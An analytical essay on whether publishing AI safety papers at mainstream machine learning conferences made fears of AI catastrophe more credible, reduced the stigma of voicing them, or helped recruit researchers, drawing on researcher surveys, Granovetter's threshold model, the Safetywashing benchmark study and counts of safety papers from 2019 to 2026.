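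Readers could instead judge the danger by who works on it. If capable people spend their careers on preventing a catastrophe, that is some evidence that the danger is real, even for someone who hasn't studied the arguments. But readers have to know that this is why the authors do the work. If a paper never mentions catastrophe, readers can easily attribute the work to curiosity or ordinary concern about reliable software.

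An author's standing doesn't have to come from safety papers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, and people would have listened to them even if no safety paper had ever appeared at NeurIPS.

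Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the 2017 NIPS paper on learning from human preferences, fits the credibility rationale better. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The papers give a machine learning researcher a reason to take that warning seriously. But he had to give the warning separately, because nobody could have inferred it from the 2017 paper's experiments on Atari games.

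Finally, the work itself might change people's minds. A student who tries to stop a cleaning robot from breaking vases will find that every penalty has a loophole, and may start to wonder what a much more capable system would do with the loopholes. That student would understand the worry better than someone who picked it up from a famous signatory. But this can only happen to people who work on the problem, who are far fewer than those who see the paper, and many of them will never connect it to catastrophe. Safety researchers who do worry about catastrophe may have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

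The most likely failure is that researchers accept the paper, and perhaps use its method, but think no more about catastrophe than before. Such success could even make the wider claim easier to ignore, because once "AI safety" includes plenty of respectable work on reliability, a researcher can support AI safety and still regard extinction as a fringe concern.

### What conference authors like to read

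*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) came closest to testing how researchers react to the wider claim. In a pilot study, Gates and Burns gave roughly 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences the same eight introductions to AI safety in the same order. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

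Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" ranked first on all three scales. A talk by Gates about interviews with roughly 100 AI researchers and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language processing, came next. Participants least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith titled "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI". In their written comments, they asked for AI researchers and empirical evidence, and complained about philosophy, speculation and the focus on existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that more technical published papers to send to researchers would be useful.

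This is good advice on what researchers will read, but the papers might not persuade them of anything about catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, and guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on as before. Another noted that an article with nothing about AI risk could have been rated highest. Participants weren't asked whether they had changed their minds. They could also see the authors' names, so they may have been rating Steinhardt's reputation as well as the writing.

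Gates's talk discussed catastrophe openly without putting researchers off, which counts against the view that the catastrophic claim has to stay out of sight. The same commenter described the talk as being about alignment and existential risk from start to finish, yet it scored 5.4 for liking, against 5.7 for Steinhardt's. Another reader calculated that a gap this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time if researchers liked the two equally. Participants may have been polite because Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although Gates said they seemed happy to criticise. They may also have liked hearing what other researchers thought.

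All eight pieces were essays, blog posts or talks, so the study could not measure what acceptance at a conference adds. Gates's interviews give some idea of how researchers respond to the arguments without a paper. Gates discussed the main arguments about advanced AI with 97 researchers, and five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The figure is high, but there was no comparison group, and "a lasting effect" need not mean more concern.

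Some LessWrong commenters defended a gradual approach. One argued that uncontroversial writing might start researchers thinking about related topics, and that in a few months or a year they might be more receptive to the argument about existential risk, or reinvent it. Another commenter was alarmed because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that they would be happy for people who dismiss existential risk to use the same approach on them, and that suggesting a topic leaves readers freer to disagree than pressing a conclusion does. That is a fair defence of the method's honesty, but neither commenter had evidence that the method works.

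### What surveys of authors show

Surveys of conference authors reach far more people and include direct questions about their beliefs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares three surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey with 524 respondents. Both teams asked how much priority safety research should have, and the probability that machines able to do every task better than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

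| Year | Where respondents had published | Want safety to have more priority | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 49% | 5% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML | 68% | 2% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 68% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six leading venues | 70% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2019, when the early safety papers were coming out. The median estimate of the probability of disaster fell over the same years, and in 2023 it was back at its 2016 level. If the papers had made the catastrophic claim more credible, as well as safety research, one would expect both numbers to have risen.

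The wording explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Few people in machine learning oppose that, and the definition doesn't mention catastrophe. They acknowledge that it also differs from the 2016 definition, and that this may account for some of the apparent growth. On a separate question, their respondents rated value alignment significantly less important than the American public did.

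Better evidence for carry-over comes from a question about an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, that a highly advanced system would do what people literally asked even when they meant something else. Respondents in 2022 rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had. In 2023, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important in the field. The problem is close to the original worry, and opinion moved in the direction we would expect if credibility carried over. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, a view similar to Ng's in 2015.

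Many researchers took the possibility of disaster seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 38 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, down from 48 per cent the year before. But these researchers probably didn't form that view by reading safety papers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, the same as respondents overall. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have got their estimates from papers on it.

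The percentages are rough. Some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction, so it isn't clear what they all had in mind. In another study, a group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5 per cent when they meant something tiny, since many others wrote 10 per cent or more. Just 15 per cent of the people it contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which gave worried researchers no special reason to reply.

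These surveys cannot show what caused any change in opinion. They sampled the field at different dates, while newcomers were joining it, and did not establish which safety papers respondents had read. ChatGPT was released and two widely publicised open letters appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, but if opinion has shifted, three years of rapidly improving systems are a more obvious explanation than conference papers from 2017.

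To isolate the effect of a paper, someone would have to question the same researchers before and after they read it, telling a random half that it appeared at NeurIPS and the other half that it was a blog post. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the before-and-after part of this design at Harvard. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on conference authors.

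### Paying authors to mention existential risk

If introductions fail to spread the argument because authors leave it out, one remedy is to pay them to include it. The organisers of the NeurIPS ML Safety workshop tried this in 2022, offering $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, which required engaging with existing arguments for the risk or with strategies for reducing it. The organisers said that, to their knowledge, the workshop was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it explicitly.

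The research topics were the four areas already set out in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", with "external safety" renamed "systemic safety". Unlike the organisers of the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, these organisers stated the motive openly.

The workshop took place, so by 2022 people could discuss existential risk under the NeurIPS name. The discreet papers of the previous six years may have made this possible. But Ng and Legg had debated long-term safety at NIPS in 2015, before most of those papers existed, and an explicit workshop might have been acceptable much earlier if anyone had proposed one. The workshop is also weak evidence of whether main-track reviewers would tolerate the same openness.

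The prizes suggest that the organisers did not expect authors to argue unprompted that their work bore on human extinction. The prizes also made it harder to know what the authors believed. A researcher with a finished paper on detecting unusual inputs could write a good account of how it bears on extinction because $50,000 was on offer. Readers would then see the argument, but the authors' apparent conviction would be weaker evidence for it.

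### When the label lends credit to the paper

The safety label can also lend credibility to work that does little for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests on which papers report progress. Their team included Hendrycks, who had called for many more safety benchmarks three years earlier. They asked whether a higher score on a safety benchmark indicates a safer model or only a more capable one.

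They collected language models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which for chat models accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

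| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Supervision of systems that know more than their supervisor | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 |
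| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave like further tests of ability, and a company can improve its results on them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this category. Bias tests mostly had low correlations with ability. Greater capability doesn't make models safer in every respect, since more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge relevant to weapons.

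A benchmark can mix up the two things without anyone intending it. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. In the form that Ren and colleagues use, this score is the sum of two terms:

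Brier score = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *p* is the proportion of answers at that confidence that are correct, and E is the average over all answers. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1, so a very accurate model gets a good Brier score almost regardless of how well calibrated it is. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

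This matters for mainstream publication because a more capable system will usually beat the baselines that reviewers look for. Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. Readers can then assume that a paper bears on catastrophe because its authors are known to care about catastrophe, whether or not it does.

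One reply is that researchers can use these benchmarks properly by comparing safety methods on the same model. This keeps capability fixed, so even the Brier score may isolate calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think researchers will stop following the norm once a benchmark becomes popular. They say early work on recognising distorted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers gradually moved away from them. They also report that Google DeepMind presented results on one part of a bias benchmark as safety results, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a contrast to the real test.

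Another objection is that the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmarks measured safety well. The results for base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into chatbots, partly answer this. Among them, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still about 0.70, and MT-Bench's was 0.64. It is harder to answer the objection that the study left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as transparency and the detection of hidden flaws, so "around half" applies to popular benchmarks and not to safety research as a whole.

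Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can distinguish, by measurement, from general progress in capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their definition can include research on human preferences, even if its benchmark scores rise with general capability, as well as research on bias and privacy. They reject definitions that limit the field to catastrophic harm from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. They point out that hate speech and bomb-making instructions from a language model have the same cause, since its training data contained both kinds of text.

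The broad definition of AI safety has many advantages for reducing harm in general, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues. But it weakens the link between the field's reputation and the credibility of the catastrophic claim. If a good paper on hiring bias is a good AI safety paper, then the rising reputation of AI safety is very little evidence about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are content with that. They think work on catastrophic risk should compete with other work on its merits, and they suspect it will not turn out to deserve special priority.

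## Reducing the stigma of working on AI risk

A paper could reduce stigma without changing anyone's mind about the risk of catastrophe. Some researchers may already worry about advanced AI but say nothing because they expect colleagues to think less of anyone who brings it up. Accepted papers might give them a safe way to speak about the problem or work on it.

### Silence as a coordination problem

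When researchers who worry about AI risk stay silent, each hears nobody else mention it and concludes that the others aren't worried, so the silence continues. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher's essay for *New Scientist*, describes something close to this. Before 2012, the researcher knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that people in the field had good reasons not to fear extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher thought the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

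People may stay silent even if everyone knows what everyone else believes, as long as it is risky to be among the first to speak. The standard model of this comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will too, because only then do the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the model fits any yes-or-no choice that becomes easier as more people make it.

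In a department of ten researchers, each person might talk openly about catastrophic risk only once a certain number of colleagues do, with thresholds running from 0 to 9. Ana has a threshold of 0, so she speaks first. Ben has a threshold of 1 and joins her, then Chloe, with a threshold of 2, joins them, and so on until all ten are speaking. If Ben's threshold were 2 instead of 1, he and Chloe would both be waiting for a second person to speak, and Ana would remain the only one talking openly about the risk.

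| People already speaking | People willing to speak if Ben's threshold is 1 | People willing to speak if Ben's threshold is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, so it stops here |
| 2 | 3 | Never reached |
| 9 | 10 | Never reached |

Granovetter writes the rule as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people who have joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) show that everyone joins on the condition that, for every whole number *L* from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or lower. Ben's extra caution means this condition fails at *L* = 1.

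The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet a visitor would find ten openly worried researchers in one department and only one, who might seem eccentric, in the other. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". So the lack of public concern about AI risk in machine learning around 2014 is poor evidence of how many people were privately worried.

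### What a publishable paper could change

In 2014, a doctoral student who wanted to work on AI systems that tamper with their own rewards risked having nothing to show a hiring committee. Once conferences accept such papers, a student can get an ordinary publication from the work and has an uncontroversial way to explain the topic to anyone who asks. Joining the field becomes less risky, so students need to see fewer colleagues do it before they are willing to join.

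How much publishing helps depends on whose threshold it lowers. If a paper brings Ben back from 2 to 1, nine more people speak. If several good papers instead lower the other seven people's thresholds to 2 but don't change Ben's or Chloe's, the average threshold falls from 4.6 to 1.8, but Ana is still the only one who speaks. And if Ben's threshold was 1 all along, the papers add nobody, because all ten were going to speak anyway.

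Nobody seems to have measured these thresholds among machine learning researchers, so we can't use the model to determine which case applied. Under the model, though, papers could have made many people a little more comfortable without changing what any of them did.

The example of ten people also makes one paper look more decisive than it could be in a field of thousands. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes deviate, with a probability that depends on how far the number of participants is from their threshold. Even when these deviations were rare, averaging about 3 per cent, groups got past gaps that would have stopped them in the original model. Sometimes a group with nobody willing to go first got started by chance. These effects were stronger in larger groups. If machine learning resembles this version, somebody would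 probably have bridged the gap eventually, and a well-timed paper mostly made that happen sooner.

Researchers must decide whether to work openly on safety problems and also whether to say openly that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Accepted papers clearly reduce the stigma of doing the work, but they reduce the stigma of voicing the fear only if readers take a safety paper as a sign that its authors share that fear, and many of these papers avoided giving that impression.

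Some researchers were silent about AI risk because it did not worry them. In Granovetter's model, such people have a threshold of 100 per cent, so no number of papers will get them to speak up. But they were probably not the whole field, since the median researcher in the 2016 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent.

### Conference reports, 2015 to 2017

Most of the people who described the mood at the time were sympathetic insiders. Krakovna, for example, reported on the December 2015 NIPS symposium "Algorithms Among Us", which she had helped to organise. Ng ridiculed the fear of AI there with his Alpha Centauri comparison, but he still wanted somebody to do the research. A student could have taken that as permission to do the work, though hardly as encouragement to talk about extinction.

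Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave more specific recommendations. He called for research on containing AI systems and on turning thought experiments, including those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, into formal problems. He was urging a NIPS audience to take Bostrom's scenarios seriously six months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so that paper could not have made this possible.

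A year later, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) highlighted six papers relevant to long-term safety from a conference with almost 6,000 attendees. Two were in the main conference, one on Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the other on a way for an agent to explore unfamiliar surroundings without getting into situations it can't reverse. The other four were at workshops, three of them at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Most of the six concerned inverse reinforcement learning, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the next year. Although the list was short, she could now recommend long-term safety papers at NIPS much as she might have recommended papers on robotics.

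In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the future of AI. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who hid his research on the subject from his professor and later learned that the professor was also researching it in secret.

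If the story is true, it is a nearly perfect case of pluralistic ignorance. But it reached readers third-hand and without names, and a speaker who wants to break a taboo will naturally choose a good example. The story shows that an audience of AI researchers recognised the situation, which is some evidence that stigma was real but doesn't tell us how common such secrecy was.

Alexander thought the programme helped reduce the stigma. The organisers had scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, so, he joked, participants could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. Prominent researchers, including public sceptics of superintelligence, heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and saw the audience applaud. Others talked about the grants they had won. Alexander concluded that the meeting had created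 common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

People in a threshold model react to how many others appear to have joined, so applause can make it easier to speak up even if half of those clapping are only being polite. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people can also drop out, and each departure makes others more likely to leave, so a consensus that rests on politeness could be fragile.

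The meeting also produced 23 principles for AI research. According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers signed them. Alexander, who attended the drafting, called most of the principles generic platitudes, such as the idea that AI should benefit everybody. So many researchers presumably signed because doing so committed them to very little.

After NIPS in December 2017, Krakovna concluded that near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was slowly becoming so. One sign of the second change was that the organisers chose *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for an oral presentation, which most accepted papers don't get. The paper addresses the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures what people want. For example, a designer who has only clean roads in mind may write one that makes a car drive too fast in snow. The paper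 proposes that the machine treat the reward function as evidence about the designer's wishes rather than as a definitive statement of them.

In January 2018, Krakovna wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that she often heard people in machine learning call the worry about superintelligence a distraction from a real problem, such as algorithmic bias, unemployment or privacy. She wanted critics to specify which resources, such as media attention, the two kinds of work were competing for. Unlike Ng's complaint, this one accuses people who worry about superintelligence of doing harm by drawing effort away from those whom AI is already hurting. Publishing a paper doesn't address this complaint and might make it worse, because the paper takes up a place at the conference.

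### Papers, meetings and famous names

These events happened so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. The Future of Life Institute's open letter came before most of the papers, the symposium came before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Asilomar came seven months after that paper. But papers, meetings and well-known supporters contribute in different ways, which the postdoc's story helps to distinguish.

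If NIPS had already been publishing papers on reward hacking, the postdoc could have proposed one to the professor as a normal project, and neither would have had to admit to fearing a catastrophe. Papers let people work on a problem without explaining why they care about it. That helps a paper get past reviewers, but it also leaves the researchers' motives unspoken. The two might have written several papers together on faulty reward functions without discovering that they had the same fear.

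A meeting can break that silence because people see one another react. Someone who reads a paper alone doesn't learn who else has read it or what they thought of it. At the talk on the taboo, everyone in the audience could see who was clapping and that others had noticed it too. Conference presentations have some of this effect, which may be a better argument for mainstream venues than peer review is. But the audience at a talk on inverse reinforcement learning is applauding the mathematics, so the applause doesn't show who supports work on AI risk.

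Famous supporters also reduce the stigma, because a junior researcher can mention that Stuart Russell or Shane Legg takes AI risk seriously, and a colleague who mocks the idea is then mocking them too. Papers contributed to this mainly by giving such people something respectable to put their names to.

### Safety papers at the main conferences, 2019 to 2026

If stigma was keeping researchers away and then fell, the number of safety papers should have grown. The fullest count comes from a 2026 project that covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety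 paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

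The share grew about 25-fold. Ninety percent of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later, and 114 date from 2019 to 2022.

The count begins in 2019, so it misses the years when the credibility rationale was most popular. It also leaves out workshops, preprints and rejected papers, which contain much of the field's work. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability is unclear, and the team adjusted its instructions to the model until the results fitted the team's own criteria. Because the model worked only from abstracts, it may have missed early papers that discussed reward functions in general terms and wrongly included recent ones that use the word "alignment". Both errors would exaggerate the growth, though hardly enough to produce a 25-fold rise.

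The count also does not measure concern about catastrophe. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this badly and that people can disagree about it. The papers' topics give some indication. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Another 942, or 40 per cent, are about training models to behave as intended, attacking them to find weaknesses, or building safeguards, all of which a company needs in order to sell a chatbot. Scheming and deception by AI systems, which is much closer to the original fear, accounts for 34 papers. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, accounts for nine.

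### ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May more than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction (Goudarzi, 2023). The rise in safety's share at conferences fits this timeline. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due before ChatGPT came out, and papers for NeurIPS 2023 were due about two weeks before the statement on extinction. Safety's share nearly tripled at the 2024 conferences, the first for which researchers could have planned most of their work after ChatGPT's release.

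The share nearly tripled from 2019 to 2022. If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached about 2.8 per cent in 2025, but it reached 6.1 per cent. The 2019 figure rests on only nine papers, and the same calculation starting from 2020 gives about 1.5 per cent. On either basis, projections from the trend before ChatGPT come to less than half of the actual 2025 share. That trend may also have had causes besides the early safety papers, such as the steady improvement of language models.

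The early papers could still have mattered by slowly bringing people close to joining, so that ChatGPT was enough to move them. In the threshold model, this would produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise. But a shock large enough to move everybody would produce the same curve even if the papers had no effect, so the yearly totals can't distinguish the two explanations.

To see who wrote the new papers, the same 2026 project searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from outside the community that had promoted safety research. An advocate of the credibility rationale can call this a success, since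 the aim was for ordinary researchers to take up the subject. But if the new authors had been privately worried and kept away by stigma, more of their papers would probably be about scheming and control. It seems more likely that most of them were studying language models, as much of the field was, and found that safety had become one of the practical problems. Comparing safety with other language-model topics over the same years would be a fairer test.

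ChatGPT is not a wholly independent explanation for safety research becoming mainstream, because OpenAI trained it with a descendant of the method in a 2017 NIPS safety paper on learning from human preferences. If ChatGPT did make safety research mainstream, that paper contributed. But it contributed because its method worked, and would have done so even if nobody had come to view the worry about catastrophe more favorably.

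The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* evidently thought that plenty of stigma remained. Its preamble says it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts take them seriously. Hendrycks, the centre's director, made the same point in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Hendrycks had an interest in presenting the signatories as a hidden majority, but he had also spent years writing technical safety papers for these conferences. He was describing pluralistic ignorance seven years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which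 suggests that the papers had not ended the silence.

In *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, a letter to his readers, Ng was still unpersuaded that AI could cause extinction. But he felt a responsibility to keep an open mind, "especially given the high regard I have for some" who believed it, and he asked readers whom he should talk to. He was much more open than in his earlier remark about Alpha Centauri, and the reason he gave was respect for particular people. One person's letter proves little about the field, but Ng had been its best-known sceptic. If accepted papers had made him more open, one might expect him to mention them.

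### Sharing a venue without working together

Even thousands of published safety papers would not show that other researchers accept the people who wrote them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied the relationship between safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mainly work on bias, accountability and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that matched only by accident. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45 per cent used only safety keywords, 46 per cent used only ethics keywords, and 9 per cent used both.

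Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorships among safety and ethics researchers, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about half. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, against 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

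The 83 per cent figure makes the division look starker than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists, so many had at least touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite holds the two communities together, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lying on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the share was still 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration arises because a few people in any such network have a great many co-authors.

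Some separation is normal, because researchers write with people who share their methods. Specialists in computer vision and in optimisation theory might look just as divided. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics or security, which already keeps some authors apart. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read or respect one another's work. The credibility rationale was mostly about relations between safety researchers and the rest of machine learning, which the study doesn't measure.

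Safety and ethics researchers can publish at ICLR and NeurIPS for years, on overlapping subjects, without working together much. Roytburg and Miller attribute part of this gap to the complaint Krakovna was hearing in 2018, that attention to existential risk takes talent and money from people whom AI is harming now. Granovetter noted that the structure of a social network can matter more than people's preferences, because people respond to those they know. A safety researcher whose co-authors all work on safety may feel no stigma, while an ethics researcher down the corridor who privately worries about existential risk may have no close colleague who admits to the same worry.

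## Recruiting researchers and students

Doctoral students do much of the research in machine learning, and some later supervise students of their own, so a new field has to attract them. In 2015, a student who worried about advanced AI and wanted to make a career of the subject needed a supervisor, a topic that would lead to accepted papers, and a record that would win the next job.

### The path through a doctorate

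A doctorate takes about five years, and the supervisor often pays for it out of research grants. A student who wanted to study AI safety had to find a professor who understood the problem, wanted to work on it and could justify the expense, and there were few such professors. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that they knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Stuart Russell who was as focused on these risks.

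Even with a willing professor, the student could struggle to publish on the topic. Reviewers at NIPS had no obvious way to judge a thesis chapter on the Löbian obstacle, so two years' work might produce only preprints, which would count for little with a hiring committee. A professor who foresaw this had good reason to suggest a different topic at the start.

Research on reward hacking avoids most of these difficulties. Any professor of reinforcement learning can supervise a thesis on it, reviewers know how to assess the experiments, and employers with no interest in safety can treat the student as a reinforcement learning researcher. Students who lose interest in safety can still get ordinary machine learning jobs, which makes the topic much less risky to take up but also makes it easy for them to leave safety research.

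A student could publish on reward hacking even in a department where everyone thought Bostrom was a crank. Publishable problems could therefore attract recruits without making broader concerns about AI risk more credible.

### Dewey's plan

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, explained its recruitment strategy in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, by comparing two possible worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, whole professions have been working on the subject for years and criticising one another's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world, so Open Philanthropy would try to make the relevant fields larger and better.

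Dewey also liked field-building because funders can track a field's growth, while they can't test which grants improved civilisation's future. He admitted that growth might not be the right goal. Growth is the kind of proxy safety researchers warn about, since a field can gain people while their work drifts away from the original problem.

Dewey had two fields in mind, AI strategy and technical research. Strategy covers how governments and companies should act as advanced AI approaches. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" because no existing academic discipline had people with the right mix of knowledge. The technical field looked much easier to build because machine learning academics already had the necessary skills. Dewey wanted them to work on reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them, and on reliability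 in situations unlike those a system was trained on.

The technical field lacked a way to get started. It needed professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops where both could discuss which questions mattered. Professors needed students to apply, students would not apply where nobody could supervise them, and workshops needed both groups to attend. Dewey called these "chickens and eggs" and thought philanthropy could help by paying for all of them.

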